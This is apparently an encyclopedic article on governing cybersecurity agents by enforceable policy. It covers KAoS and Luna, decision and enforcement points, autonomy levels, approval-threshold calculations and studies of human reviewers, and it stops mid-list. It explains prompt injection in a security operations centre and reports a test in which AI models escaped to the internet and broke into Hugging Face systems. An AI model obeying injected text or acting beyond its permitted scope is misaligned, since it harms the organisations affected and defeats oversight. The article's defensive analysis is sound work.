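# Governing software agents by policy in cybersecurity operations

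## Software agents, security operations and enforceable policy

Policy-based governance controls software agents, programs that pursue a task for someone and choose at least some of their own actions. An administrator writes rules on what the agents may, must and must not do, and separate software compares the agents' actions with those rules. Because the rules are kept outside the agents' code, an administrator can change them while the agents run. Researchers in network management developed the approach from the late 1980s onwards, and others later applied it to software agents. In cybersecurity, agents watch networks, investigate alerts and sometimes act against an attacker. Acting against an attacker carries its own risks, since disconnecting the wrong computer can halt the service the attacker was targeting.

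### From alert to containment

Much of this work happens in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Computers, network equipment and cloud services all keep logs, and most organisations generate more data than such a centre can process, according to MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022). Detection software searches this data and raises an alert when something resembles an attack, such as a staff laptop starting to send traffic to an address on a list of known malicious servers. An analyst then triages the alert, deciding whether it deserves attention and how soon.

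Incident handlers then investigate. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, describes their work as verifying that an incident has occurred, gathering and analysing evidence, and acting to limit the damage, find root causes and restore operations. For the laptop, they must find out which program sent the traffic, whose account it ran under and whether other machines have contacted the same address. Limiting the damage usually begins with containment, which means stopping an attack from spreading, for example by disconnecting the laptop or disabling its owner's account.

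Not everyone in the centre is authorised to take all of these steps. MITRE advises a centre to obtain a charter, signed by the organisation's executives, that sets out its scope and authorities. NIST notes that leadership may reserve decisions on high-impact responses, such as shutting down a critical service. It also says that a contract with an outside provider should cover any restrictions on the provider's authority to act, such as its authority to deactivate services immediately. A software agent that takes part in containment also needs to be given authority to act.

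Agents first took over some of the work of reading network records. *Human-Agent Teamwork in Cyber Operations* (Bunch, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) describes agents that process records of network traffic. One agent parses the records, and others tag them in parallel, for instance when an address is on a watchlist or a record matches an alert from an intrusion detection system. Further agents combine the tags into patterns, so an analyst sees a labelled distributed port scan (many machines probing a network for open entry points) instead of the tangle of connecting lines that older displays showed. In tests the agents parsed up to 60,000 records a second. The rate fell to 39,000 with a shared cache and seven tagging agents, which Bunch and colleagues concede is too slow for some large applications. They also foresaw agents changing system configurations to improve security, but the applications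 they describe in detail only analyse data.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) cites a workshop paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou on using AI agents to fill gaps in a security operations centre's tools.

### Scripts, older agents and language-model agents

Much of the automation in security operations centres uses fixed scripts rather than agents. A fixed script runs the same steps in the same order every time. For example, it might check whether an address is on the watchlist and, if so, block it and open a ticket. Anyone who reads the script can tell in advance what it will do, but it does not cover cases its writer did not foresee.

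The agents that Bunch and colleagues describe had more latitude. They ran on Luna, a Java framework, and developers programmed the methods the agents could use. The agents coordinated with one another, responded to changing conditions and, in some designs, learned new attack patterns from the traffic. Still, each agent had a finite set of possible actions that people could inspect. Luna included a tool that read an agent's code and turned selected methods into terms for rules.

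A language-model agent is a software agent whose choices come from a large language model that can call tools, which are functions that can, for example, search logs, query a database or disconnect a machine. According to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with five partner agencies, these systems differ from earlier uses of language models in that they pursue underspecified objectives and make long-term plans. Their operator may supply little more than a goal, such as minimising a server's downtime, and the model works out how to achieve it. Some systems create other agents to handle subtasks. The same prompt can also produce different actions on different occasions.

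Reviewing code in advance is a large part of governing a script, but it does very little to govern a language-model agent, because nobody can tell from the agent's code what it will do next. However, the model acts on the outside world through tool calls, each with a named function and named arguments that ordinary software can inspect. Joshi and colleagues report that several industry frameworks now agree that, because the model's reasoning is not deterministic, a deterministic check independent of the model is needed at the point where the action takes place.

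### What makes a policy enforceable

Security staff already use the word "policy" for a written document, which causes some confusion. An incident response policy in NIST's sense contains a statement of management commitment, definitions, guidelines for ranking incidents, and the roles that have authority to confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. It relies on people to read it and comply. In the governance of agents, a policy is a machine-readable rule on an agent's actions that software other than the agent enforces, and the written kind is better called a policy document. Winslett (2009), in slides for a conference talk, made much the same distinction. The slides list statutes such as HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and an organisation's own rules on access as policies intended for humans, and policies for authorisation, logging or data retention as intended for computers.

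In *Dynamic policy enforcement in JBI information management services*, Donnelly, Madden and colleagues observe that errors often arise when staff translate English-language policies into many low-level rules on access, resources and configuration. Their remedy was a relatively small number of policies with formally defined meanings.

An operator can write "never disconnect a server" into a language model's prompt, and the model may well follow the instruction, but nothing compels it to. A2AS, an industry security framework, relies mainly on placing policies in the model's context in this way. According to Joshi and colleagues, its designers acknowledge that variations in the model's reasoning can lead it to misinterpret policies or comply only partially.

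The weakness matters most under attack. Prompt injection is text planted in material that an agent reads, so that its language model takes the text as an instruction. ASD's ACSC gives the example of a phishing email whose text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware; the planted text can also arrive indirectly, in web search results. Agents in a security operations centre are unusually exposed because they have to read suspicious emails, malicious files and records of hostile connections, and attackers write much of this material. The model's context then contains both the operator's instruction and the attacker's text, and the model has to tell them apart.

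An enforced policy does not depend on the model resisting injection. If an injection causes an agent to attempt a forbidden action, the system that Joshi and colleagues propose blocks the action and issues a notice of violation. They do not claim to protect the model's reasoning. They compare their system to access control in an operating system, which cannot stop someone from tricking a user into running a malicious program but limits what the program can do.

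Some current products fall between the categories. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a service in which administrators write constraints in natural language, and a separate engine evaluates each proposed tool call and denies any that violates the constraints or departs from the user's intent. This is enforcement because the check happens outside the agent. But natural language leaves more to interpretation than a formal rule, so administrators can be less certain how the engine will treat a borderline call.

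### One action and its check

Policy systems usually divide the work between two components. The decision point compares a requested action with the policies and returns a decision. The enforcement point intercepts the action and carries out the decision. In *Policy-Based Governance of Complex Distributed Systems*, Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari attribute the standard form of this model to the IETF and the DMTF, two bodies that set network standards.

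Suppose a centre runs a containment agent under one rule that lets it disconnect staff laptops and another that forbids it to disconnect servers. The laptop from the earlier alert looks infected, so the agent calls the function that cuts a machine off from the network. The enforcement point holds the call and sends the decision point a description of the agent, the action and the machine. The decision point finds the rule on laptops and approves the call, and the enforcement point lets it proceed. If the agent had tried to disconnect the mail server, the decision point would have refused, and the call would never have reached the network equipment. None of this requires the agent to consent or even to have information about the process, which Bradshaw and colleagues consider a defining feature of policy enforcement.

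The rule on laptops is a permission, because it allows an action in a given context, and the rule on servers is a prohibition. In KAoS, the policy system behind Luna, these are called positive and negative authorizations. The centre might add an obligation, which requires an action when a stated trigger occurs. For example, the agent must notify the analyst on duty after disconnecting a laptop. A waiver lifts an obligation in stated circumstances, such as a training exercise. Neither the laptop rule nor the server rule covers printers, so the default applies. Under default deny, the system refuses every action that no rule expressly permits, so the agent may not disconnect a printer.

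If an employee's laptop also runs as a server, the permission and the prohibition both apply to it, and the centre needs an order of precedence to decide which prevails. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of classes and their relations. If the system's ontology defines a mail server as a kind of server, the prohibition on servers also covers mail servers and any other kind that someone adds later. Each verdict should leave an audit record of the action, the policy that allowed or refused it, and the authority behind it.

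### Why IHMC built Luna

Researchers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Pensacola developed Luna. They had worked on agent frameworks for more than fifteen years and had not expected to need another, but Bunch and colleagues write that no existing platform met their requirements when they turned to cybersecurity. They named Luna after Tristán de Luna y Arellano, the founder of Pensacola, and put it under the control of KAoS. Policy plays a part in meeting each of the three requirements they list.

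Security was the first concern. In earlier projects, the researchers had found people reluctant to deploy agents with much autonomy because the agents' freedom and unpredictability might lead them to do undesirable things. According to the researchers, enforced policies removed this obstacle by guaranteeing that agents would always act within specified bounds, which assured people that even highly capable agents were trustworthy, predictable and safe.

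Much of the case for policy-based governance rests on that claim, but the evidence for it is slight. Bunch and colleagues present it as a lesson from experience and report no comparison of how readily people accept agents with and without enforced bounds. The guarantee was also incomplete in Luna, where KAoS checked the messages between components but not the methods that an agent invoked on its own. The idea is still reasonable, because administrators can often specify what an agent must never do even when they can't predict its behavior, and enforcement lets them use that partial knowledge. Whether people are right to feel assured depends on how well the bounds are drawn.

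The platform also had to let analysts define tasks without programming, because threats change constantly and software that only developers can alter will lag behind them. The IHMC group had concluded from work on military, space and intelligence applications that many common tasks can be expressed as obligations, each with a trigger and a required action. For example, an analyst could require a progress update each time an agent identified a new address from which criminals control a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. KAoS also allowed collective obligations, which specify what a group of agents must do but not which of them should do it.

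The remaining requirement was support for teamwork between people and agents. Analysts needed to see how an agent was progressing and to redirect it when priorities changed, and these were the parts of teamwork that IHMC had developed furthest by 2012. The researchers called the working cycle they had in mind coactive emergence. An analyst with a hypothesis about an attack expresses it through policies that direct the agents. The agents gather and interpret data within those policies and present their findings on a display. The analyst then revises the hypothesis and changes the policies. Policies in Luna therefore served to steer agents as much as to restrain them, which is easy to miss in later writing because it focuses mainly on security.

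### The lineage of policy systems

KAoS was one of several policy systems whose development overlapped. It began in the 1990s as an agent architecture and became, by Bunch and colleagues' account, the first policy framework to use an ontology. Ponder, which dates from around 2001, covered both authorisations and obligations, and Bradshaw and colleagues regard it as the most influential and most widely deployed rule-based policy language. Rei, from the early 2000s, also used ontologies and took its concepts from deontic logic, the logic of permission and duty. In Rei, a waiver is called a dispensation. XACML, a standard from the consortium OASIS, was initially limited to permitting or denying access and became one of the most widely used languages for that purpose. Writing in the early 2010s, Bradshaw and colleagues found no commonly accepted policy language, no real large-scale deployment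 of policy management and no sign of further development on Rei since 2005. Newer engines have since changed this for permissions and prohibitions. Open Policy Agent and Cedar both evaluate rules outside the application they govern, and Google Cloud has a gateway that applies access policies to agents' communication with tools and other agents. Joshi and colleagues, including Lalana Kagal, who worked on the original Rei, have revived it for language-model agents as a prototype called AgenticRei. Their reason is that Open Policy Agent's rule language and Cedar can allow or refuse an action but have no native construct for a duty that follows from allowing it.

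### Security and accountability in 2026

Security and accountability are the two motives that recur in the 2026 literature, and the guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners covers both. CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced it on 1 May as joint work with the Australian centre, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies sort the risks of language-model agents into five categories:

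- Privilege risks arise when an agent holds more access than its task requires, or when an attacker takes over an agent's identity and the access that goes with it.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices at set-up, such as unvetted outside components, poor separation between agents, or permissions that the system checks at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks are the ways in which an agent may act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable.
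- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and the outside world, through which a single error or compromise can spread.
- Accountability risks arise when the architecture of a system obscures what caused an action, so that responsibility for it becomes hard to trace.

The agencies illustrate the categories with invented scenarios rather than real incidents, and do not estimate how often any of them occurs. Rules can address some of the listed problems better than others. Checking every action against policy directly addresses excess access and stale permissions. A rule can address an agent's unexpected behaviour only once that behaviour results in an action the rule covers, and agents can pass false information to one another without breaking any rule.

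One of the scenarios shows how a security failure becomes an accountability failure. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. Because the attacker acts under a trusted identity, the logs look legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice.

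It can be just as hard to tell who is responsible when there is no attacker. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that divide responsibility for an agent among three teams: product staff for the model, engineers for the infrastructure and compliance staff for the policy. When someone disputes an action, none of the three can work out who authorised it. ASD's ACSC and its partners ask organisations to settle in their policy documents who is legally accountable and who owns the risk, and to subject every action an agent takes to a central decision point.

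## Deciding what an agent may do alone

An organisation that wants an agent to help contain attacks must decide which actions the agent may take without approval. ASD's ACSC and its partners want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. They recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Containment actions also need to be rated by how much harm a delay could cause, because an attacker can do further damage while the agent waits for an answer.

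### Rating the actions

A hypothetical hospital has 5,000 computers. Of these, 4,800 are used for office work and 200 are clinical machines, which run equipment such as patient monitors and scanners. The security team has an agent that investigates alerts and can disconnect a computer from the network.

The team first lists everything the agent could do, based on the functions it can call rather than its intended job, because an agent may use a function for something nobody planned. When one function can have very different consequences, the team lists each use separately, such as disconnecting a laptop in the billing office and disconnecting a patient monitor.

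The team then rates each action on four points. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the action, and how fast. Reach is how many people and systems it affects. Harm from error is the damage the action causes if the alert behind it was false. Harm from delay is what the hospital loses if the agent waits.

The team uses these ratings to assign each action to one of four categories. The agent can be allowed to act alone and leave only an audit record, allowed to act if it tells a person at once so that they can reverse the action, required to ask first, or forbidden to take the action.

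| Action | Reversibility | Reach | Cost of error | Cost of delay | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the logs | Nothing to undo | One query | Low | Moderate | Act alone |
| Disconnect an office laptop | Within minutes | One employee | Low | High | Act and report |
| Disable a doctor's account | Within minutes | Every system the doctor uses | High | High | Ask first |
| Disconnect a clinical machine | The machine, but not harm to a patient | One or more patients | Very high | High | Ask first |
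| Delete log records | None | Every later investigation | High | None | Never |
| Enter a computer outside the hospital | None | Unknown | Unknown | Varies | Never |

Some of these ratings hide difficulties. Reconnecting a clinical machine is easy but does not undo an alarm missed while it was offline. Reach also grows with repetition. The hospital would hardly notice the loss of one office laptop but could not admit patients if it lost a thousand. The team therefore lets the agent disconnect up to ten office machines an hour before it has to ask. The scheme also depends on the hospital's inventory correctly listing which machines are clinical.

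No list of actions is complete, so a policy also needs a rule for unlisted ones. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that blocks dangerous actions, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends everything else to a person. A default-deny rule would instead refuse everything else, which spares people the approval requests but may stop the agent while it is responding to an unfamiliar attack. According to the same paper, coarse categories block safe actions, while fine ones become hard to maintain.

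### The Security Autonomy Matrix

These decisions easily end up scattered across tool settings and the memories of whoever configured them. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Lenny Zeltser (2026) proposes recording them in one table, with a row for every security workflow in which an agent's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. He cites a 2026 survey by the training company SANS in which 41% of organisations reported using generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, and another 39% reported using it informally with no policy.

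Each row names a workflow and records five decisions about it. The hospital's row for containment might look like this:

| Decision | What it records | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How independently the agent may take each kind of action | Searches logs alone; disconnects up to ten office computers an hour and reports each one; asks before disconnecting a clinical machine |
| Accountable person | Who answers for the agent's actions | Head of security operations |
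| Gate | Where a person approves, overrides or rolls back an action | The duty analyst approves clinical disconnections and can reconnect any computer |
| Residual risk | The harm that remains possible, and the safeguard that limits it | Up to ten wrong office disconnections an hour, each reversible within minutes |
| Reevaluation trigger | Events that reopen the decision, and the date the row expires | Any wrong clinical disconnection, or a new model; expires 31 March 2027 |

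Zeltser distinguishes authority, which is what an agent may do, from autonomy, which is how independently it may do it. The matrix has five levels of autonomy, adapted from the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. In a summary for SANS, Zeltser describes them as follows:

- Manual: a person does all the work.
- Advisory: the agent recommends an action and a person carries it out.
- Supervised: the agent carries out the action once a person has approved it.
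- Conditional: the agent acts within set limits and a person handles the exceptions.
- Independent: the agent acts on its own and a person audits its actions afterwards.

Zeltser considers the step from Supervised to Conditional the largest, because from Conditional onward the agent can act without a person approving each action. A level applies to a kind of action, not to the agent as a whole. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails might read every mailbox without approval but need approval for each deletion.

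Under Zeltser's test, an agent may act alone if someone can reverse a mistake before the damage spreads. A team can sometimes redesign an action so that it passes this test. If the phishing agent moves messages to a recoverable quarantine instead of deleting them, an administrator can restore a legitimate one, and the agent can handle routine removals alone. The hospital could likewise cut a computer off from everything except the security team's management system, so that the duty analyst can reconnect it without walking to the ward.

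Every grant of autonomy also has an end date, so somebody has to justify renewing it. Without an end date, permissions persist until somebody thinks to withdraw them, as in the agencies' scenario of a procurement agent whose access nobody reviewed after deployment. An agent can earn more autonomy through a good record, and the row lists what would take it away, such as removing two legitimate messages in a quarter. A significant change of model also reopens the decision, because the agent earned its autonomy with the old model.

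The matrix, which Zeltser calls an authorization policy, does not enforce anything by itself. In agent governance terms, it is a policy document until someone turns its rows into machine-readable rules. An expiry date, for example, has an effect only if the system starts refusing the action, or asking about it, when the date passes.

### When acting at once costs less than asking

Weighing the spread of damage against the speed of reversal still takes judgment, but a short calculation makes that judgment easier to inspect. Let p be the chance that an alert about a computer is true. Let C be the loss from disconnecting the computer wrongly, and L the extra loss if a real attack continues while the agent waits for approval.

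If the agent disconnects the computer at once, it makes a mistake only when the alert is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it asks first, the hospital loses something only when the alert is true, and the expected cost is p × L. A true alert leads to a disconnection in both cases, so the cost of that disconnection cancels out. Acting at once is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

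p > C / (C + L)

Suppose the hospital sets L at $5,000. Wrongly disconnecting an office laptop costs $200 in lost work, so the threshold is 200 / 5,200, or about 4%. For a clinical machine, the hospital sets C at $50,000 to allow for postponed treatment and the risk to a patient. The threshold is then 50,000 / 55,000, or about 91%.

At the 4% threshold, the formula justifies disconnecting laptops even if 24 out of every 25 disconnections are mistakes. Each mistake would do more harm as employees lost patience or found ways around the agent. An attacker could also plant weak evidence against hundreds of laptops and let the agent take them offline. The limit of ten disconnections an hour guards against both problems, which the formula misses because it treats each alert separately.

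L depends on how quickly someone answers. If a ten-minute wait loses $5,000 and the only analyst on call at night takes an hour, L rises to about $30,000, assuming the damage grows steadily. The threshold for a clinical machine then falls to about 63%. A hospital might reasonably give its agent more freedom at night, or pay for a second analyst instead.

The best estimate of p is usually the share of similar past alerts in the same organisation that turned out to be true. A language model's stated confidence is a poor substitute unless somebody has compared it with outcomes.

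The calculation depends on two assumptions that are not quite true: that the approver always judges correctly, and that waiting on a false alert has no downside.

### The approval load

Even when an alert is false, waiting for approval takes staff time, because a person has to review the request. If the agent makes 400 requests a day and an analyst needs three minutes for each, the reviews take 20 staff hours a day. A single approver on duty around the clock would spend five-sixths of the time on them.

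The requests would also queue. If they arrived at random, each would wait seven and a half minutes on average before the approver opened it, and a real attack would continue during that wait. The false alerts therefore raise L for the true ones.

Letting the agent disconnect office computers without approval removes most of this load. If alerts are spread evenly across the hospital's computers, 4% concern clinical machines. That leaves 16 requests a day, which take 48 minutes to review.

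### How well people review an agent's proposals

Some studies have tested the assumption that approvers judge correctly, though few have tested it on containment itself. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) studied 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft, using Microsoft's agent for sorting reported emails. Each analyst judged 25 emails. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short justification, and a control group of 52 had no help from AI. The agent had made no mistakes on the emails in the study, so Bono planted some by reversing verdicts and attaching plausible justifications.

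The agent misled analysts more when it wrongly cleared a malicious email than when it wrongly flagged a harmless one. When it cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. When it called a harmless email malicious, 54% of the analysts who saw the verdict agreed with it. In the control group, 48% made the same mistake without seeing a verdict, so the difference could easily be chance.

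Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts, and that having them review the emails an agent has cleared brings little benefit. The second conclusion is debatable, because even the analysts who saw the wrong verdict caught 54% of the attacks the agent had missed, and nobody would have caught any of these without review. The result on malicious verdicts is more worrying for the hospital, because a false "malicious" verdict leads to a wrong disconnection, and about half of the analysts let it through.

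Analysts were much more willing to overrule an agent in a field study at a large university's security operations centre. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026) built an agent that gathered evidence and drafted reports but could not change any system. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets. They kept at least some of its text in 98 tickets but its verdict in only 72, and they deleted its recommended action in 34. They never added a stronger action than the agent had proposed.

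Local knowledge explains part of the difference. The agent marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of encrypted tunnel, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. In effect, the analysts knew the value of p for their own network, which the agent lacked. Bono's analysts came from outside and had no such knowledge. This suggests that someone who knows the machines should approve clinical disconnections. However, Banstola and colleagues did not independently check whether the analysts' decisions were right, and the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent.

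What the approver sees also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers, who were not security analysts, to approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe proposals:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals approved | Median time |
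|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to a statement of the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers approved fewer unsafe proposals when they saw more information, but they took longer. The linked screen's advantage over the plain log, estimated at about eight percentage points, is uncertain because the margin of error includes zero. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe proposals.

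In a smaller experiment with 12 analysts and 12 graduate students, Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, varied how an AI system explained its recommendations about alerts. Participants judged 65% of the alerts correctly when they saw only a confidence level, 71% with a prose explanation, 78% when they could see what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with a confidence level that opened into a structured explanation. Novices tended to trust the prose too much. Rajhans did not test anyone without AI, so we cannot tell from these results whether it helped. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, found that 58 people without security expertise raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions when they worked with a language model.

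A security team that marks every difficult action "ask first" may also just be postponing the decision until an analyst is busy. In a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that took seven actions beyond its assigned task. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never", and blocked about 20 percentage points less. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about an overreaching action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. The tasks were domestic ones, such as buying travel insurance, and trained analysts may well be stricter.

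Some people stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Because the paper examines only reports of failures, it does not show how often automatic approval causes harm.

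The hospital's calculation changes if its approvers make mistakes. Suppose they perform like the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts in Bono's trial, who approved 54% of false alerts and rejected 12% of true ones. Suppose also that an unstopped attack costs $100,000. Asking first then prevents only 46% of wrong disconnections, so the saving from asking falls from $50,000 to $23,000 for each false alert. The cost of asking about a true alert rises from $5,000 to $16,400, because some attacks now go unstopped. The threshold for disconnecting a clinical machine without asking therefore drops from 91% to about 58%.

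A mathematical model in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) gives a similar result. When analysts who are right 90% of the time review every alert instead of a small share, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the detection rate also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%.

These numbers are rough, since sorting emails differs from disconnecting a patient monitor, and an approver in a hospital can telephone the ward. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies examine how analysts decide when one kind of error does much more harm than the other, as is the case in the hospital. A low threshold also does not necessarily justify letting the agent act alone, because it may be cheaper to give the approver a better screen and more time.

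### Low-risk tasks or faster response

The six agencies say organisations should use language-model agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until testing methods and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency. Under a strict reading, a hospital should not use agents to contain security incidents.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* allows more autonomy. The directorate foresees AI running several response playbooks (prepared sequences of steps for known kinds of incident) at machine speed, while people keep the high-impact decisions. It advises limiting autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible, and requiring a person's approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". These two rules are compatible if people approve a type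 of action in advance, with limits, and the agent then carries out individual cases. Otherwise, disconnecting a laptop could fall under both rules, since it is reversible but changes the laptop's state.

Curt Aubley (2026) goes further in *Autonomous AI Defense*, arguing for taking AI "off the leash" so that defenders can detect and remove threats at machine speed. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports from the Black Hat security conference that human approval is not always advisable when companies are about to deploy thousands of agents. The approval load and the studies of how people review both support this point. The Australian Signals Directorate itself lists overreliance and oversight fatigue among the risks, and acknowledges that attackers' use of AI leaves defenders less time to respond.

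An agent can also save time on work that needs no authority to act, such as investigation. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a wargame about a seaport in which an AI assistant cut investigations from three hours to one. A three-minute approval adds little to an hour of investigation, so a cautious organisation can gain much of the benefit from an agent that only reads. When the assistant later received more freedom, analysts had to reverse some blocks it was not meant to make. This is evidence for supervising agents, and it also shows why the agencies care so much about reversibility.

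Practitioners seem torn about using language models. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of people who work in security operations, only a minority of participants would trust a language model to decide autonomously. They worried more about over-reliance than about invented facts, because a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm. Yet many were willing to adopt the models, citing competitive pressure. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, finds that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work.

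The dispute narrows once a team rates individual actions. For office laptops, the case for speed is strong because mistakes do little harm and are quickly undone, while waiting can do far more harm than it prevents. For clinical machines, the agencies have the better argument as long as a competent approver can answer in time. A team can also test broader permissions on past alerts before they take effect, and extend them gradually.

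### Agents that cannot reach a commander

In some military settings, nobody can answer the agent. A NATO research group that worked from 2016 to 2020 designed an autonomous intelligent cyber-defence agent (AICA) for such cases. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018) sets out the design for military networks that enemy malware has already entered. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron and Panico, 2018) gives the example of isolated vehicles, which human operators cannot easily access or respond to fast enough.

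Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, assumes that malware has compromised a computer on a vehicle and has cut or faked its link to the remote security team. The agent runs on the vehicle, where it works out the state of the system and prepares one or more plans. A selector then compares the plans with the agent's goals and constraints and drops unsuitable steps. The agent carries out the chosen plan, monitors its effects and adjusts. Some situations, such as an attacker taking control of a moving car, require a response within seconds. When there is no time to plan, the agent uses simple rules that link a condition to an action.

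Losing contact changes the threshold, because L becomes the loss from an attack that runs its course rather than the loss from a short wait. If that loss were $1 million for one of the hospital's clinical machines, the threshold would fall from 91% to about 5%. Kott makes the same comparison in words, weighing the risk that the agent harms a friendly computer against the losses if it does nothing, and accepts that the agent may break the computer it is defending or delete important data.

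Kott also argues against human intervention during an operation even when the link works. He compares it to a passenger grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car when a pedestrian appears. The passenger is out of practice and probably less alert than the car, and cyber-defence involves faster events and far more data. Kott argues by analogy and offers no experiment that compares agents with and without intervention. The argument concerns decisions that must be made within seconds, so it has little bearing on a hospital where an analyst can answer in ten minutes.

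In this design, people control the agent by setting its goals, choosing its training data and testing it beforehand. While it runs, they can change its goals and constraints without taking over individual actions. In exceptional cases the agent may have to contact a human controller, switch to a fail-safe mode or destroy itself. Kott also wants a clear protocol for handing responsibility from the agent to the remote centre and back.

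That protocol needs care, because an agent that gains authority whenever it loses contact gives an attacker a reason to cut the link. A commander can reduce the danger by deciding before deployment which actions the agent may take when isolated, and by keeping that list short.

### Acting outside one's own network

Kott allows even these military agents to take destructive actions only on the computer where they reside. An agent may copy itself to another computer only in exceptional circumstances that its operators have specified, and only within a friendly network whose owners have agreed to it.

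A hospital has stronger reasons to act only within its own network. Attackers often work through computers they have hijacked, so the machine that appears to be attacking the hospital may belong to another hospital. The security team cannot know what else that machine does and cannot restore it after a mistake. In many countries, entering it without permission is a crime, even for the victim of an attack. Blocking its traffic at the hospital's own firewall happens inside the network, so the team can rate that action like any other.

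An agent may cross the boundary even when no one has given it such a task. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI's models, while trying to solve a hacking benchmark, exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for the test. The directorate still expects agents to become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, but advises starting with lower-risk uses and setting explicit limits on what agents may plan and execute.

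Less noticeable actions can cross the boundary too. An agent that uploads a suspicious file to an outside scanning service may send patient records with it, and nobody can recall them. Banstola and colleagues avoided part of this problem by running their language model on a machine inside the centre, so internal addresses and names stayed on the university's network. The hospital could let its agent look up an attacker's address in an outside database but require an analyst to approve any file before it leaves.

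## Writing the rules

The hospital has decided what its agent may do, but software cannot enforce those decisions until someone states them more precisely. The entry "disconnects up to ten office computers an hour" leaves open which machines are office computers, who keeps the count, and whether a laptop an analyst has already reconnected still counts towards the ten. Although people would settle such questions as they came up, a decision point needs the answers in advance, in terms it can compare with a request.

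### The KAoS sentence

Every KAoS rule has four parts: an actor, a constraint, an action and the action's attributes. The actor is an agent, a person or a group. The constraint is whether the actor is authorised or obligated to act. The attributes narrow the action, for example by target, time or requester. In "the containment agent is authorised to disconnect a computer in the billing office", the attributes are that the target is a computer and that it belongs to the billing office. The rule reads like English, but each part is a term from the system's ontology, so its meaning does not vary.

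Bunch and colleagues use two templates of this kind in Luna:

- For authorizations: an actor is (or is not) authorised to perform an action with certain attributes.
- For obligations: an actor is (or is not) obligated to perform an action with certain attributes, before (or after) a trigger event.

These two templates produce permissions, prohibitions, obligations and waivers. If a duty comes "before" the trigger event, the system can delay the event until someone has done the duty, but if it comes "after", the system can only respond to a breach.

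Bunch and colleagues illustrate the templates with two network operations centres that cooperate but do not fully trust each other. Each centre has its own KAoS domain, a group of actors under a common set of policies. One domain is default-deny and the other is default-allow, so an action that no rule mentions is refused in one centre and goes ahead in the other. The centres work together in a shared environment, a software container in which agents run. Outsiders may use the environment but may not stop it, and an agent from outside needs approval before it moves in. In the form of the templates, the arrangement comes to roughly three sentences:

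- Agents from the other centre are authorised to use the shared environment.
- Agents from the other centre are not authorised to stop the shared environment.
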